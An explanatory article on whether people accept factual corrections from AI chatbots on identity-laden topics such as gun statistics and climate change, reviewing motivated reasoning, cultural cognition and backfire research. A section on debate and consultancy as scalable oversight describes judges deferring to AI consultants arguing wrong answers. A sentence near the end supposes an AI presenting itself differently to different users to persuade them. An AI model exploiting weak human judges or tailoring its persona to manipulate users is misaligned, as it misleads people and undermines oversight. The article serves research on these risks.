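# Will people accept factual corrections from AI when the facts threaten their group identity?

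## What it means for a fact to threaten a group identity

People sometimes resist facts that count against what their political, religious or cultural group believes. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this resistance for decades, mostly using corrections from journalists, scientists or the experimenters themselves. Many people now put factual questions to AI systems, and it is not obvious whether they accept corrections more or less readily from a machine. This also matters to AI developers because some methods for keeping AI systems truthful depend on people accepting true answers they dislike.

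Suppose one American supports stricter gun control and believes that 40 percent of guns in the United States are sold without a background check. Another supports gun rights and believes that Americans use guns in self-defence 2.5 million times a year. Each asks a chatbot about their figure, and the chatbot replies that the figure is false.

Senator Bernie Sanders gave the 40 percent figure on television in February 2018, and FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, rated it false in *Sanders Uses Stale Gun Sales Stat*. The figure comes from a 1994 telephone survey. In a 2015 survey of 1,613 gun owners, 22 percent of those who had recently acquired a gun had done so without a background check, and the share was 13 percent among those who had bought one. The self-defence figure is harder to verify. A National Academies review compares the 2.5 million estimate with one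 of roughly 116,000 from a different national survey. According to The Trace (2022), a news outlet that covers guns, the RAND Corporation found 2.5 million "not plausible" but also thought the government's much lower figure was probably an underestimate. Gun-rights advocates still cite numbers of this size. American Rifleman's *A New Armed Citizen Survey That is Endlessly Fascinating—and Politically Incorrect* (2026) reports 2.2 million uses a year, while in a Rutgers study fewer than 1 percent of people with access to a gun said they had used it defensively in the previous year. A chatbot therefore has good evidence for calling the 40 percent figure false, but if it flatly says the same of the 2.5 million figure, it claims more than researchers know, and a gun-rights supporter would have some reason to object.

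Neither person needs the exact number for anything practical. It matters to them because of group identity, a person's sense of belonging to a political, religious or cultural group whose members share certain beliefs. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) says that some factual positions become "a badge of membership". A fact threatens a group identity when accepting it would mean giving up one of these positions, or at least looking less loyal to the group. Most facts about guns, such as the weight of a particular pistol, pose no such threat.

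### Why a person might hold on to the figure

Suppose the gun-control supporter puts the chance that the 40 percent figure is roughly right at 80 percent, which is odds of 4 to 1. This is her prior belief: what she thought, and how confidently, before she saw the correction. The chatbot then describes the 2015 survey. Suppose also that such a survey result is eight times as likely if the figure is wrong as it is if the figure is right. Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem tells a reasoner to multiply the prior odds by it:

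4/1 × 1/8 = 1/2

Her new odds are 1 to 2, a probability of about 33 percent. People don't do this calculation in conversation, but it sets the standard that the weight she gives the survey should depend on how good the survey is. People can depart from that standard in several ways.

Motivated reasoning is the broad term for reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) argues that people tend to reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. The wish need not involve a group. A man who bought a pistol after a burglary may want to think the purchase was sensible, and so may be less critical of any survey that makes defensive gun use look common, even if he has never met another gun owner.

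Identity-protective cognition is a kind of motivated reasoning in which people weigh evidence in a way that protects their standing in a group they value, usually without noticing. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School leads the cultural cognition research programme, which explains disputes over facts in this way. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017), he argues that people resist correction more when the misinformation affirms their identity than when it threatens it. In the example, the gun-control supporter decides that an online survey of gun owners is worthless, though she would have praised the same method if it had produced a figure of 45 percent. Her error follows her group's position, so if the leading gun-control organisations dropped the 40 percent figure, her objection to online surveys should fade.

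Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, does not depend on belonging to a group. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that it is usually unwitting and occurs even when people have no stake in the answer. In one classic task, people are told that the numbers 2-4-6 follow a hidden rule and try to discover it. Many guess "successive even numbers", test the guess only with more even numbers, and never find out that the rule was, say, any three rising numbers. A politically indifferent person who once read the 40 percent figure in a magazine might likewise discount the newer survey simply because it clashes with what he remembers. A change in the group's position would not affect his view.

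Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion instead of by its logic. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. One invalid argument was roughly that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but the premises do not establish it. The students accepted 92 percent of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 8 percent when it was not. For valid arguments the shares were 92 and 46 percent, so logic affected their answers mostly when the conclusion was hard to believe. The gun-rights supporter would make this error if he endorsed the argument that the true number must be 2.5 million because people who scare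 off an attacker seldom call the police. The premise may well be right, but it does not establish that number or any other.

These tendencies are hard to tell apart from the outside, since any of them can end with a person telling the chatbot it is wrong. Researchers also use the terms differently. Nickerson counts the defence of cherished beliefs as a motivated form of confirmation bias, whereas Kahan wants to keep the two separate. He argues that group identity may have produced both the person's prior belief and her treatment of new evidence, so the belief appears to cause that treatment when the identity is the actual cause. To separate the effects of belief and identity, an experimenter has to change what the evidence means for the group without changing the prior belief, as some of the cultural cognition experiments do.

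### What can happen after a correction

People can also respond to a correction in ways other than accepting or rejecting it. The invented numbers below show how strongly the gun-control supporter believes the 40 percent figure, from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

| Response | Before | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Acceptance for a while | 80 | 35 | 70 |
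| Durable acceptance | 80 | 35 | 38 |
| Backfire | 80 | 90 | 90 |

A correction backfires when it leaves a person believing the falsehood more strongly than before. The distinction between backfire and rejection matters to anyone deciding whether to issue corrections, because backfire does harm rather than just wasting effort.

A person may also accept the fact but keep the attitude or the vote that went with it, a response left out of the table because it concerns attitudes. Sanders's office did something close to this. His spokesman told FactCheck.org that the senator had used the best information he had, and then said that "whether it's 40 percent or 22 percent", millions of Americans still acquire guns without checks and nobody should be able to buy one that way. The 22 percent figure covers all acquisitions, although Sanders had spoken of sales, where the figure is 13 percent. Such cases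 are not always disguised resistance. Someone who wants universal background checks may want them just as much at 13 percent as at 40, in which case the policy view never depended on the statistic.

These distinctions explain much of the apparent conflict between studies. Three research teams could correct the same mistaken figure for the same group of gun-control supporters and get different results, all of them correct. One might ask about the figure five minutes later and find that the correction worked. Another might ask a month later and find that the effect had mostly gone. The third might ask how people intend to vote and find no change. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, therefore tests separately whether a politician's supporters accept a fact-check and whether they then think differently of the candidate.

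### How researchers measure acceptance

Researchers usually ask people how likely they think a claim is, from 0 to 100, then show them the correction and ask again. Answers can also change because people see the question twice, or because some participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to receive either the correction or something irrelevant, and compare the groups. If belief falls from 80 to 60 among those who saw the correction and from 80 to 76 in the control group, the correction accounts for 16 points of the 20-point fall. Researchers ask again some weeks later to test whether that effect lasts.

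Asking people for their views beforehand can also distort their later answers. Kahan notes the objection that participants in a well-known 1979 experiment on capital punishment, having just stated a view on a contentious issue, may have felt bound to deny that any evidence had moved them. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking only afterward and comparing the answers of randomly assigned groups.

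Results can also look different depending on how they are reported. A fall from 40 to 30 percent is a fall of 10 percentage points, but a 25 percent reduction. Kahan gives a made-up example about climate change. Daphne, a Democrat, thinks there is a 33 percent chance that humans are the main cause of global warming. Rita, a Republican, puts it at 1 percent. Both read a study and give it the same weight, a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves Daphne to 60 percent and Rita to 3 percent. Daphne has moved 27 percentage points and Rita only 2, but Rita's estimate has tripled while Daphne's has less than doubled. If the researcher counts only who thinks the claim is more likely true than not, Daphne has changed her mind and Rita has not.

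Kahan's full example has three Democrats and three Republicans, two of whom already knew the study and so had no reason to change their views. The number of Democrats who accept human-caused warming rises from two to three, while the number of Republicans stays at one. The gap between the parties widens even though everyone weighed the evidence fairly. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of identity-protective cognition unless researchers also account for what people believed and knew at the start.

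### When the person is the judge of an AI

So far the AI has been the messenger, meaning whoever the recipient thinks a correction comes from. In AI safety research, the person also checks the AI. Scalable oversight means methods people can use to check AI systems that know more or can do more than the people checking them. A developer who wants to know whether a model's answers are true would normally ask someone who knows the subject, but for some questions the model may know more than anyone available.

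Debate is one such method, which *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and co-authors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks the winner. The hope is that a false case is harder to defend when an able opponent is looking for its flaws. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over whether a claim about COVID-19 was true. They took turns for three rounds, and the judge could question either side after each pair of speeches. Judges recorded a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the debate.

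In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single AI argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. The judge questions the AI and then decides. Experimenters usually assign the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the AI will be right only half the time. Doing better requires some ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

A stubborn judge can do more harm than a stubborn reader of fact-checks, because developers may train the AI on the judge's verdicts. When the gun-control supporter dismisses the chatbot's correction, the immediate result is that one person goes on believing a wrong number. Developers already train models on human ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce more of what people rated highly. As Rahman and colleagues point out, this method relies on people to catch the model's errors.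 Training on debates would reward whichever debater won. If most of the judges favour gun control and keep awarding the win to the side defending the 40 percent figure, the model learns to defend it and will repeat it to people who had no stake in the matter. Collecting thousands of verdicts partly cancels out random mistakes but not those the judges share. Rahman and colleagues did not train GPT-4o on their judges' verdicts, so this danger is an inference from how training works.

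Besides resisting an AI that is right, judges can over-defer to one that is wrong. Both happened in Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions. In 83 sessions, a consultant argued for the right answer to a judge who had started with the wrong one, and the judge stayed wrong about a quarter of the time. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. On these numbers, over-deference was the more common failure, even on a subject as politically charged as COVID-19.

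Recchia and colleagues also found plenty of deference on questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of an invented language, none of which has an evident tie to group identity. They told 192 participants that a model, a now very dated version of GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right, and let them question it. When the model's original answer was right, the odds that participants gave to it rose about 4.5-fold on average. When it was wrong, the odds still more than doubled. Participants finished with 71 percent of answers correct, against 75 percent for the model alone, so they would have done slightly better by accepting its answer every time. Few of them probably cared much about the grammar of an invented language, and someone defending a group's position may well be harder to persuade, whether the AI is right or wrong.

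## The view that group loyalty blocks correction

The main reason to expect such stubbornness is the cultural cognition thesis, which holds that people tend to form beliefs about disputed facts that fit the values of the groups they identify with. Kahan and his co-authors think most people reason well enough. They argue that on a few subjects, people use that ability to keep their beliefs in line with their group's, and that more information gives them more material for doing so. A more common explanation of why the public disagrees with scientists is that people know too little science or reason carelessly, in which case clearer information should help.

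### Why siding with the group can pay

One person's belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, because she is one voter among millions. If she is wrong, neither she nor anyone she cares about faces any greater danger. But her friends and colleagues may care a good deal about what she thinks. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about global warming, and an English professor in Boston who tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Both might well find their coworkers avoiding them.

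Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a good climate policy would be worth $10,000 to the refinery worker over his lifetime, and that changing his mind raises the chance of getting it by one in ten million. Changing his mind is then worth a tenth of a cent to him. If it also carries a 1 percent chance of ending a friendship he values at $5,000, it costs him $50. He does better to believe what his workmates believe, whether or not it is true. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) call this way of handling information "expressively rational" because it serves the person's interest in showing where he belongs. They do not think it is good for society, because if everyone does the same, the country fails to agree on facts it needs for its safety. Explaining this to the refinery worker would not help, since his change of mind would still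 achieve almost nothing.

The argument is weaker than it looks because the sum above counts only the benefit to the worker himself. If the policy is worth $10,000 to each of 300 million Americans, then a one-in-ten-million chance of getting it is worth $300,000 to the country, which is much more than the value of a friendship. Error is "costless" only for people who ignore the benefit to others, though perhaps most people do ignore it when they think about politics.

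The man could also accept the evidence privately and keep quiet about it, since his workmates can punish only what he says. Kahan answers that identity-protective cognition is mostly unconscious, so people find the evidence that favors their group's view convincing and never face a choice between honesty and friendship. Sincere believers probably also arouse suspicion less often than people who are pretending. This explanation is plausible, but none of the three studies described below measured what participants stood to lose by dissenting, and in the 2012 paper Kahan and colleagues present it as provisional and still in need of experimental tests.

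The thesis also applies to far fewer facts than people sometimes suppose. Kahan and colleagues point out that Americans do not divide into camps over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off dangerous radiation. On such subjects, people of all outlooks find someone knowledgeable and usually come to believe something close to what the best evidence supports.

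### How the researchers define the groups

Cultural cognition researchers often sort Americans by two scales of values instead of by party. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. People near the hierarchical end are comfortable with authority that follows fixed characteristics such as gender, race and class, while people near the egalitarian end want to reduce such inequalities. The researchers ask survey respondents, for instance, whether the country needs to dramatically reduce inequality between rich and poor, white people and people of colour, and men and women.

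The other scale runs from individualism to communitarianism. Individualists think people should secure their own well-being without society's help or interference, while communitarians think society should look after the common welfare, even if that means overriding some individuals' wishes. One item is about whether the government should limit people's choices when they get in the way of what is good for society.

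Most disputes about environmental and technological risk set hierarchical individualists, who score in the top half of both scales, against egalitarian communitarians, who score in the bottom half of both. Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, which the government would have reason to restrict if pollution or warming were a serious danger. Egalitarian communitarians already blame commerce and industry for social inequality, so they find it easy to believe that both are also dangerous. When the two groups disagree about whether the atmosphere is warming, they therefore end up arguing over whose way of life deserves respect.

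These groups overlap only partly with the parties. In the 2012 study, the average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. Yet the two groups differed more over climate change than the party and ideology measures alone would predict for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. This is some evidence that the scales measure loyalties that party labels don't capture. But several of the items are close to political opinions themselves, so the results may partly show that people who hold one set of political opinions tend to hold another.

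### Science literacy and concern about the climate

If ignorance explained the climate dispute, people who knew more science would worry more about warming, and the best informed people in both groups would disagree least. Kahan and colleagues tested both predictions in a survey of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, then answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and fourteen mathematical word problems. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, though many people first think it costs 10.

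Knowledge made almost no difference to concern about the climate in the sample as a whole. Concern had a correlation of −0.05 with science literacy and −0.09 with numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. According to a post by the researchers' Cultural Cognition Project, the less concerned people got 12.6 of the 22 questions right on average, and the more concerned got 12.3. Values made a very large difference. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4.

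The paper became well known for finding that the two groups were further apart in their worry about the climate among people with high test scores than among people with low ones. Higher scores went with slightly more worry among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the groups was also wider among high scorers when the researchers asked about nuclear power.

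This is good evidence that scientific education would not settle the matter by itself, but weaker evidence for the cultural cognition thesis. Test scores account for less than 2 percent of the variation in concern within either group, so the widening is a modest addition to a gap that was already more than four points. Because the study was a survey rather than an experiment, it also cannot show why the gap widens. People who do well on science tests may follow the news more closely and have a better idea of what their side thinks.

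### Who counts as an expert

An experiment avoids part of this problem because the researcher decides what each participant sees. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman described one in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They asked a representative sample of 1,500 American adults to imagine a friend who was thinking of reading a book to learn about a disputed risk. Participants saw the author's photograph, his excellent academic credentials and a passage from the book, and said whether he seemed a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The fictional author's photograph and credentials stayed the same, but some participants read a passage in which he called climate change an established danger and others read one in which he called the evidence unsettled.

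When the author said climate change was an established danger, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely to accept him than hierarchical individualists were. The researchers found the same kind of pattern for the disposal of nuclear waste and for laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Both groups, then, would have said that they respect experts, and both used the man's conclusion to decide whether he was one. (Doubting an expert who says something that seems plainly wrong can also be quite reasonable, a rival explanation that has its own section below.)

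If people pick their experts this way, they will also misjudge what most experts think, because the scientists they think of as real experts will be the ones who agree with them. Kahan, in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, uses this to explain why campaigns about scientific agreement have disappointed their backers. At least six studies between 2004 and 2013 measured how many climate scientists or papers accept human-caused warming. The press covered them widely, and an advocacy group led by former Vice President Al Gore featured the message in a $300 million campaign. Gallup polls over the same decade showed no lasting shift in American opinion on the causes of warming.

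A laboratory study of ninety people in Perth, Australia, had been more encouraging. Those who heard that 97 percent of climate scientists agree afterwards put the share at 88 percent on average, against 67 percent in the control group. They also agreed somewhat more that carbon dioxide emissions cause climate change, at 4.4 on a five-point scale against 4.0. Kahan thinks the campaigns delivered a different message from the laboratory study, which presented the figure as a piece of information. Outside the laboratory, people met it in places like a series of online videos that named Republican members of Congress, quoted the 97 percent and then called the politicians radical and dangerous. A Republican watching one of these would mostly learn that people who quote the figure look down on him.

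That is a shrewd observation, but the polls are weaker evidence than Kahan suggests. Opponents of climate policy were running expensive campaigns in the same years, and nobody knows what American opinion would have been without the consensus studies.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

In the programme's best-known experiment, Kahan and colleagues (2013) asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a table of made-up results. Some participants saw results from a medical trial in which one group of patients with a rash used a new skin cream for two weeks and another group did not. The table showed how many patients in each group got better or worse. Participants saw only the four counts in the middle columns below and needed to work out the totals and percentages, at least roughly.

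| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

The question was whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. Two flawed shortcuts suggest that the cream works. One is to look only at the top row, where 223 patients got better and 75 got worse, but this leaves out what happens to untreated rashes. The other is to look only at the "got better" column, where 223 patients recovered with the cream and 107 without it, but this leaves out the fact that more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without.

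The right comparison is between the two rates:

223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 ≈ 0.748

107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 ≈ 0.836

About 75 percent of patients got better with the cream and about 84 percent without it, so the patients who used it did worse. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Across all versions of the problem, 59 percent of participants got it wrong, more than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

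Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as the results of a study of cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns in public. The columns now showed how many cities had seen crime fall or rise over the next year. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half the participants on each topic, which reversed the right answer without changing the numbers. Each participant saw one of the four resulting versions.

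| Heading above 223 and 107 | What the shortcuts suggest | Right answer | Whose politics the right answer suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash got better | The cream helps | The cream does harm | Nobody's |
| Rash got worse | The cream does harm | The cream helps | Nobody's |
| Crime decreased | The ban cuts crime | The ban raises crime | Conservative Republicans' |
| Crime increased | The ban raises crime | The ban cuts crime | Liberal Democrats' |

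Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, describe the last of these versions. Crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 of the cities without one and fell in 21. Crime therefore fell in about 25 percent of the cities with a ban and about 16 percent of the others, but a hurried reader who sees the 223 concludes that bans do great harm.

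Participants also took a nine-question numeracy test. When the table was about the skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than everyone else. Among those who got at least seven questions right, roughly the top tenth, 75 percent read the table correctly. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well. When the table was about the gun ban, only 57 percent of the top tenth read it correctly, although the arithmetic was identical.

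Politics accounted for most of the difference. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who would welcome the right answer with people who would not. Among people with three correct answers on the numeracy test, those who would welcome the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it. Among people with seven correct answers, the gap was 45 points.

The explanation is that numerate people compared the rates when they disliked the answer that the shortcuts suggested. If the shortcuts suggest that bans cut crime, a numerate conservative dislikes that answer, compares the rates and finds that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban. A numerate liberal likes the first answer and stops there. When the headings are swapped, the liberal compares the rates and the conservative stops at the first answer. In the model, being good with numbers raised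 a liberal Democrat's chance of reading the table correctly by 32 points when the right answer was welcome and by 11 when it was not. For a conservative Republican, the figures were 21 and 3.

People who were bad with numbers seem to have tried to read the table and got it wrong. They did worse than the others even when their party's answer was the right one. If people had ignored the table and ticked their party's answer, both groups would have done equally well in those cases.

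The size of this well-known effect is very uncertain. The gap grew by 20 points, from 25 to 45, but the margin of error on that increase is 16 points either way, so the true increase could be as small as 4. The study also had few highly numerate people. The most numerate tenth of its 1,111 participants, divided among four versions and two political sides, comes to about 14 people in each group, and the estimates for them rely on a curve that the researchers fitted to everybody else. Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, found no sign that numeracy widens the gap.

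The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that a person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that bans raise crime. They suggest that many people on both sides already doubted that such a ban would work. If so, prior beliefs affected how people read the numbers, independently of group loyalty. That makes it harder to tell how much of the partisan gap comes from protecting an identity and how much comes from liberals and conservatives already having different expectations about guns.

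### What people know and what they say they believe

In his later work, Kahan argues that many surveys on these subjects fail to measure what people know. His clearest example is evolution. For years, the official test of American science literacy included the statement that human beings developed from earlier species of animals, and counted "true" as the right answer. Kahan gave this statement to about 2,000 people along with a broader test of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Among people with average scores, those who were not very religious had about an 80 percent chance of saying "true", compared with about 30 percent for those who were fairly religious. Religious people with very high scores were no more likely to say "true" than religious people with low scores.

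Kahan then put the words "According to the theory of evolution" in front of the statement, and the difference between religious and non-religious people disappeared. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that correct answers rose from 55 to 81 percent overall. The religious participants already knew what the theory says, but the original wording made them choose between showing that they knew it and staying true to their faith. The National Science Board, which publishes the official figures, has left the statement out of its literacy score since 2010, largely for this reason, according to the National Center for Science Education's summary, *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2016*.

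Kahan found a similar result for climate change. He asked the same people whether the earth is warming mainly because of human activity. Among those with average scores on the science test, liberal Democrats had close to an 80 percent chance of saying yes, and conservative Republicans less than 20 percent. Among people with high scores, the figures were 90 and 13 percent. He also gave everyone a climate science quiz, mostly about what climate scientists believe. The left and the right did about equally well. Most people on both sides knew that carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere and that scientists expect flooding on the coasts.

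The two sides even made the same mistakes. Large majorities of both wrongly thought that scientists expect global warming to cause more skin cancer. Only about one person in ten knew that melting the ice at the North Pole would not raise the sea level, because that ice is already floating. The people who did best on the quiz were the most divided when Kahan asked whether they themselves believed in human-caused warming.

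The quiz can't establish whether conservatives secretly accept climate science. An atheist can correctly describe what Catholics believe about the Eucharist without believing it, and a conservative may likewise know what climate scientists think and consider them mistaken. Kahan discusses this possibility and replies that in surveys, people on both sides deny that their own view goes against the scientific consensus. But if the same conservatives who deny the consensus in a survey can describe it correctly in a quiz, one of the two answers does not show what they really think. Kahan suspects the survey answer, since a question about whether there is a consensus can sound like a question about whether one's friends are stupid. He may be right, but once a researcher can set aside an answer as an expression of identity, it becomes hard to say which answers would count against the theory.

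Even if the interpretation is in doubt, people can learn what the evidence shows without accepting it. Kahan cites classroom research in which students who rejected evolution learned how natural selection works about as well as their abilities allowed, and still rejected evolution afterwards. A chatbot's correction might have the same effect. The gun-control supporter could accurately report that the 2015 survey found 22 percent and still say she believes the 40 percent figure. A researcher would then count the correction as a success if the question was what the survey found, but not if it was what she believed.

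### What this predicts for corrections from AI

None of these studies involved an AI system or tested how participants responded to being told they had made a mistake, so applying the results to AI corrections requires an extra inference. Still, if people resist a fact because of what accepting it would imply about them, an AI that explains the fact more clearly or answers every objection will not address the reason they resist. Better arguments should therefore leave the gap between the groups about the same. The gap should be wider among cleverer recipients, since they are better at finding faults in an argument they dislike.

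An AI system could also give ordinary people the skill with numbers that caused trouble in the gun experiment. Participants who were bad with numbers often missed the right answer even when it suited them, because they couldn't do the sum that a chatbot could now do for them. A conservative who sees a table that seems to favour gun bans can ask a chatbot to check the numbers, while a liberal may not think to ask. If people use chatbots only to check results they dislike, they will gain the numerate participants' skills and use them just as selectively.

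The experiment on experts also suggests that a chatbot may struggle to earn people's trust on everyday subjects and then rely on that trust when it has to tell them something unwelcome. The fictional author's excellent credentials had little effect on people who disliked his conclusion. On this view, many users would judge whether a chatbot is reliable on guns by what it tells them about guns, even if it had been right about their recipes, tax forms and spreadsheets.

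Even if one accepts Kahan's account, some features of a conversation with an AI could make correction easier. The refinery worker's workmates can't see what he types at home, so changing his mind there need not affect his standing with them until he mentions it. A chatbot can give the 97 percent figure without the jeering in the videos, which makes the exchange more like the laboratory in Perth than like the campaigns. It can also work out both rates in a table before the user settles for a shortcut. How much this helps depends on how far identity-protective cognition has become a habit that people keep up when no one is watching. The three studies leave that open, though their participants still divided along group lines when they answered online with none of their friends looking on.

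Kahan thinks correction can work, but he wants communicators to change what a fact means to a group before they argue about whether it is true. In the 2012 Yale press release *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy*, he calls for discussions in which no group feels that accepting evidence is "akin to betrayal of their cultural group". One method is to use messengers from several cultural backgrounds, which his team tried with arguments about the HPV vaccine. An AI system could presumably copy the method by presenting itself differently to different users, though people might reasonably object if they found out.

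When debate is used as an oversight method, a developer can respond to mistakes caused by difficult questions by choosing more capable judges or training the AI debaters to explain themselves better. This view predicts that neither remedy should work if the judges are protecting a group identity. More capable judges might even do worse, because they would be better at finding respectable reasons to award the win to the side they already favoured. The prediction applies only to the few questions that have become signs of group membership. Kahan would expect more capable judges to do better on contract law or the grammar of an invented language.

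## The view that good evidence moves people in every group

Other researchers, mostly political scientists, accept that Americans disagree about facts along party lines but doubt that this is because people refuse evidence. When these researchers give people an unwelcome fact directly, people on both sides usually shift their beliefs somewhat towards it.

Suppose the supporters of one party put the chance that a false claim is true at 80 percent on average, and the supporters of the other party put it at 40 percent. After both groups read the same correction, their averages fall to 70 and 30 percent. Each group has moved 10 points in the right direction, but the gap is still 40 points and the first group still thinks the claim is probably true. Someone who saw only the later numbers, such as in an opinion poll, could easily conclude that the first group had ignored the correction. On this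 view, the gap mostly reflects where the two groups started, which depends on what their leaders told them and what news they followed.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues that people of all political groups respond to information in the same direction and by about the same amount. He illustrates this with American opinion in 1998 on whether President Bill Clinton had had an affair with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. In April, 32 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans believed he had. By the end of July, the figures were 46 and 84 percent. Both parties had moved 14 points, so the gap between them was still 38 points.

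### The backfire effect

For several years, many journalists and researchers feared that corrections could strengthen the false beliefs they were meant to correct. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. In autumn 2005, 130 students read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them. All of the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them.

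Conservatives who read the correction were twice as likely to agree as those who did not read it. The researchers found a similar pattern the following spring, when they corrected Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue.

| Claim | Students | Agreed without the correction | Agreed with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons (2005) | 33 conservatives | 32% | 64% |
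| | 97 others | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue (2006) | 60 conservatives | 36% | 67% |
| | 136 others | 31% | 28% |

Nyhan and Reifler suggested that when people mentally argue against an unwelcome fact, they think of reasons for their original view and may end up with more of those reasons in mind than before.

The evidence was thin even then, because the 2005 experiment included only 33 conservatives and the doubling comes down to the answers of about five students. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2006 with a simpler question about the weapons, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed. The researchers also corrected a claim popular with liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. That correction did not change liberals' minds by a statistically reliable amount, but it did not backfire either. In *Why “backfire effects”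 do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) complains that people nevertheless cited the earlier paper as proof that all corrections do harm.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) ran a far larger test, with more than 10,100 people across five experiments, and found no backfire on any of the 52 issues for which they tested corrections. They had expected plenty, and they told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had run studies during the presidential primaries and chosen the most controversial politicians and statements they could. An early version of the work, from 2016, covered 36 topics and found one backfire, again about Iraq's weapons, which disappeared when the researchers asked a simpler question. The wording may have mattered because the statement in the 2005 experiment included an excuse for the missing weapons, that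 Saddam had hidden them. Students who had just read that investigators found none may have felt more need for that excuse.

Corrections also moved people in every group towards the facts on most of the 52 issues. The effect was statistically significant for liberals on 85 percent of the issues, for moderates on 96 percent and for conservatives on 83 percent, according to *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks.

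Later studies have mostly agreed. *Processing political misinformation*, which tested explanations of claims made by Donald Trump, found no backfire in either of its two experiments. Coppock adds that Porter and Wood later tested more than fifty corrections for a book and again found no backfire. The remaining reports of backfire come from subgroups of larger samples, and these subgroups differ from study to study, as one would expect if some of the results were due to chance. Many of these studies also measured belief with a single question, which makes chance results more likely.

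Nyhan himself now calls backfire "extremely rare in practice", and most researchers in the field agree. His review also cites meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others), which find that corrections make beliefs moderately more accurate, though less so in real-world politics. The published average effect may be too high because journals prefer positive results. Corrections may still backfire occasionally, but that risk gives fact-checkers little reason to withhold them.

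### Do both sides move equally?

Groups can move by different amounts even when none of them backfires. If one group moves 10 points towards the evidence and another moves 3, neither has backfired, but the second may still be protecting its identity. Coppock distinguishes a strong form of his hypothesis, in which information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak form, in which no group moves away from the evidence. He readily gives up the strong form, because a large enough experiment will always find some difference between groups. He defends the weak form and adds that the differences are usually too small to matter politically.

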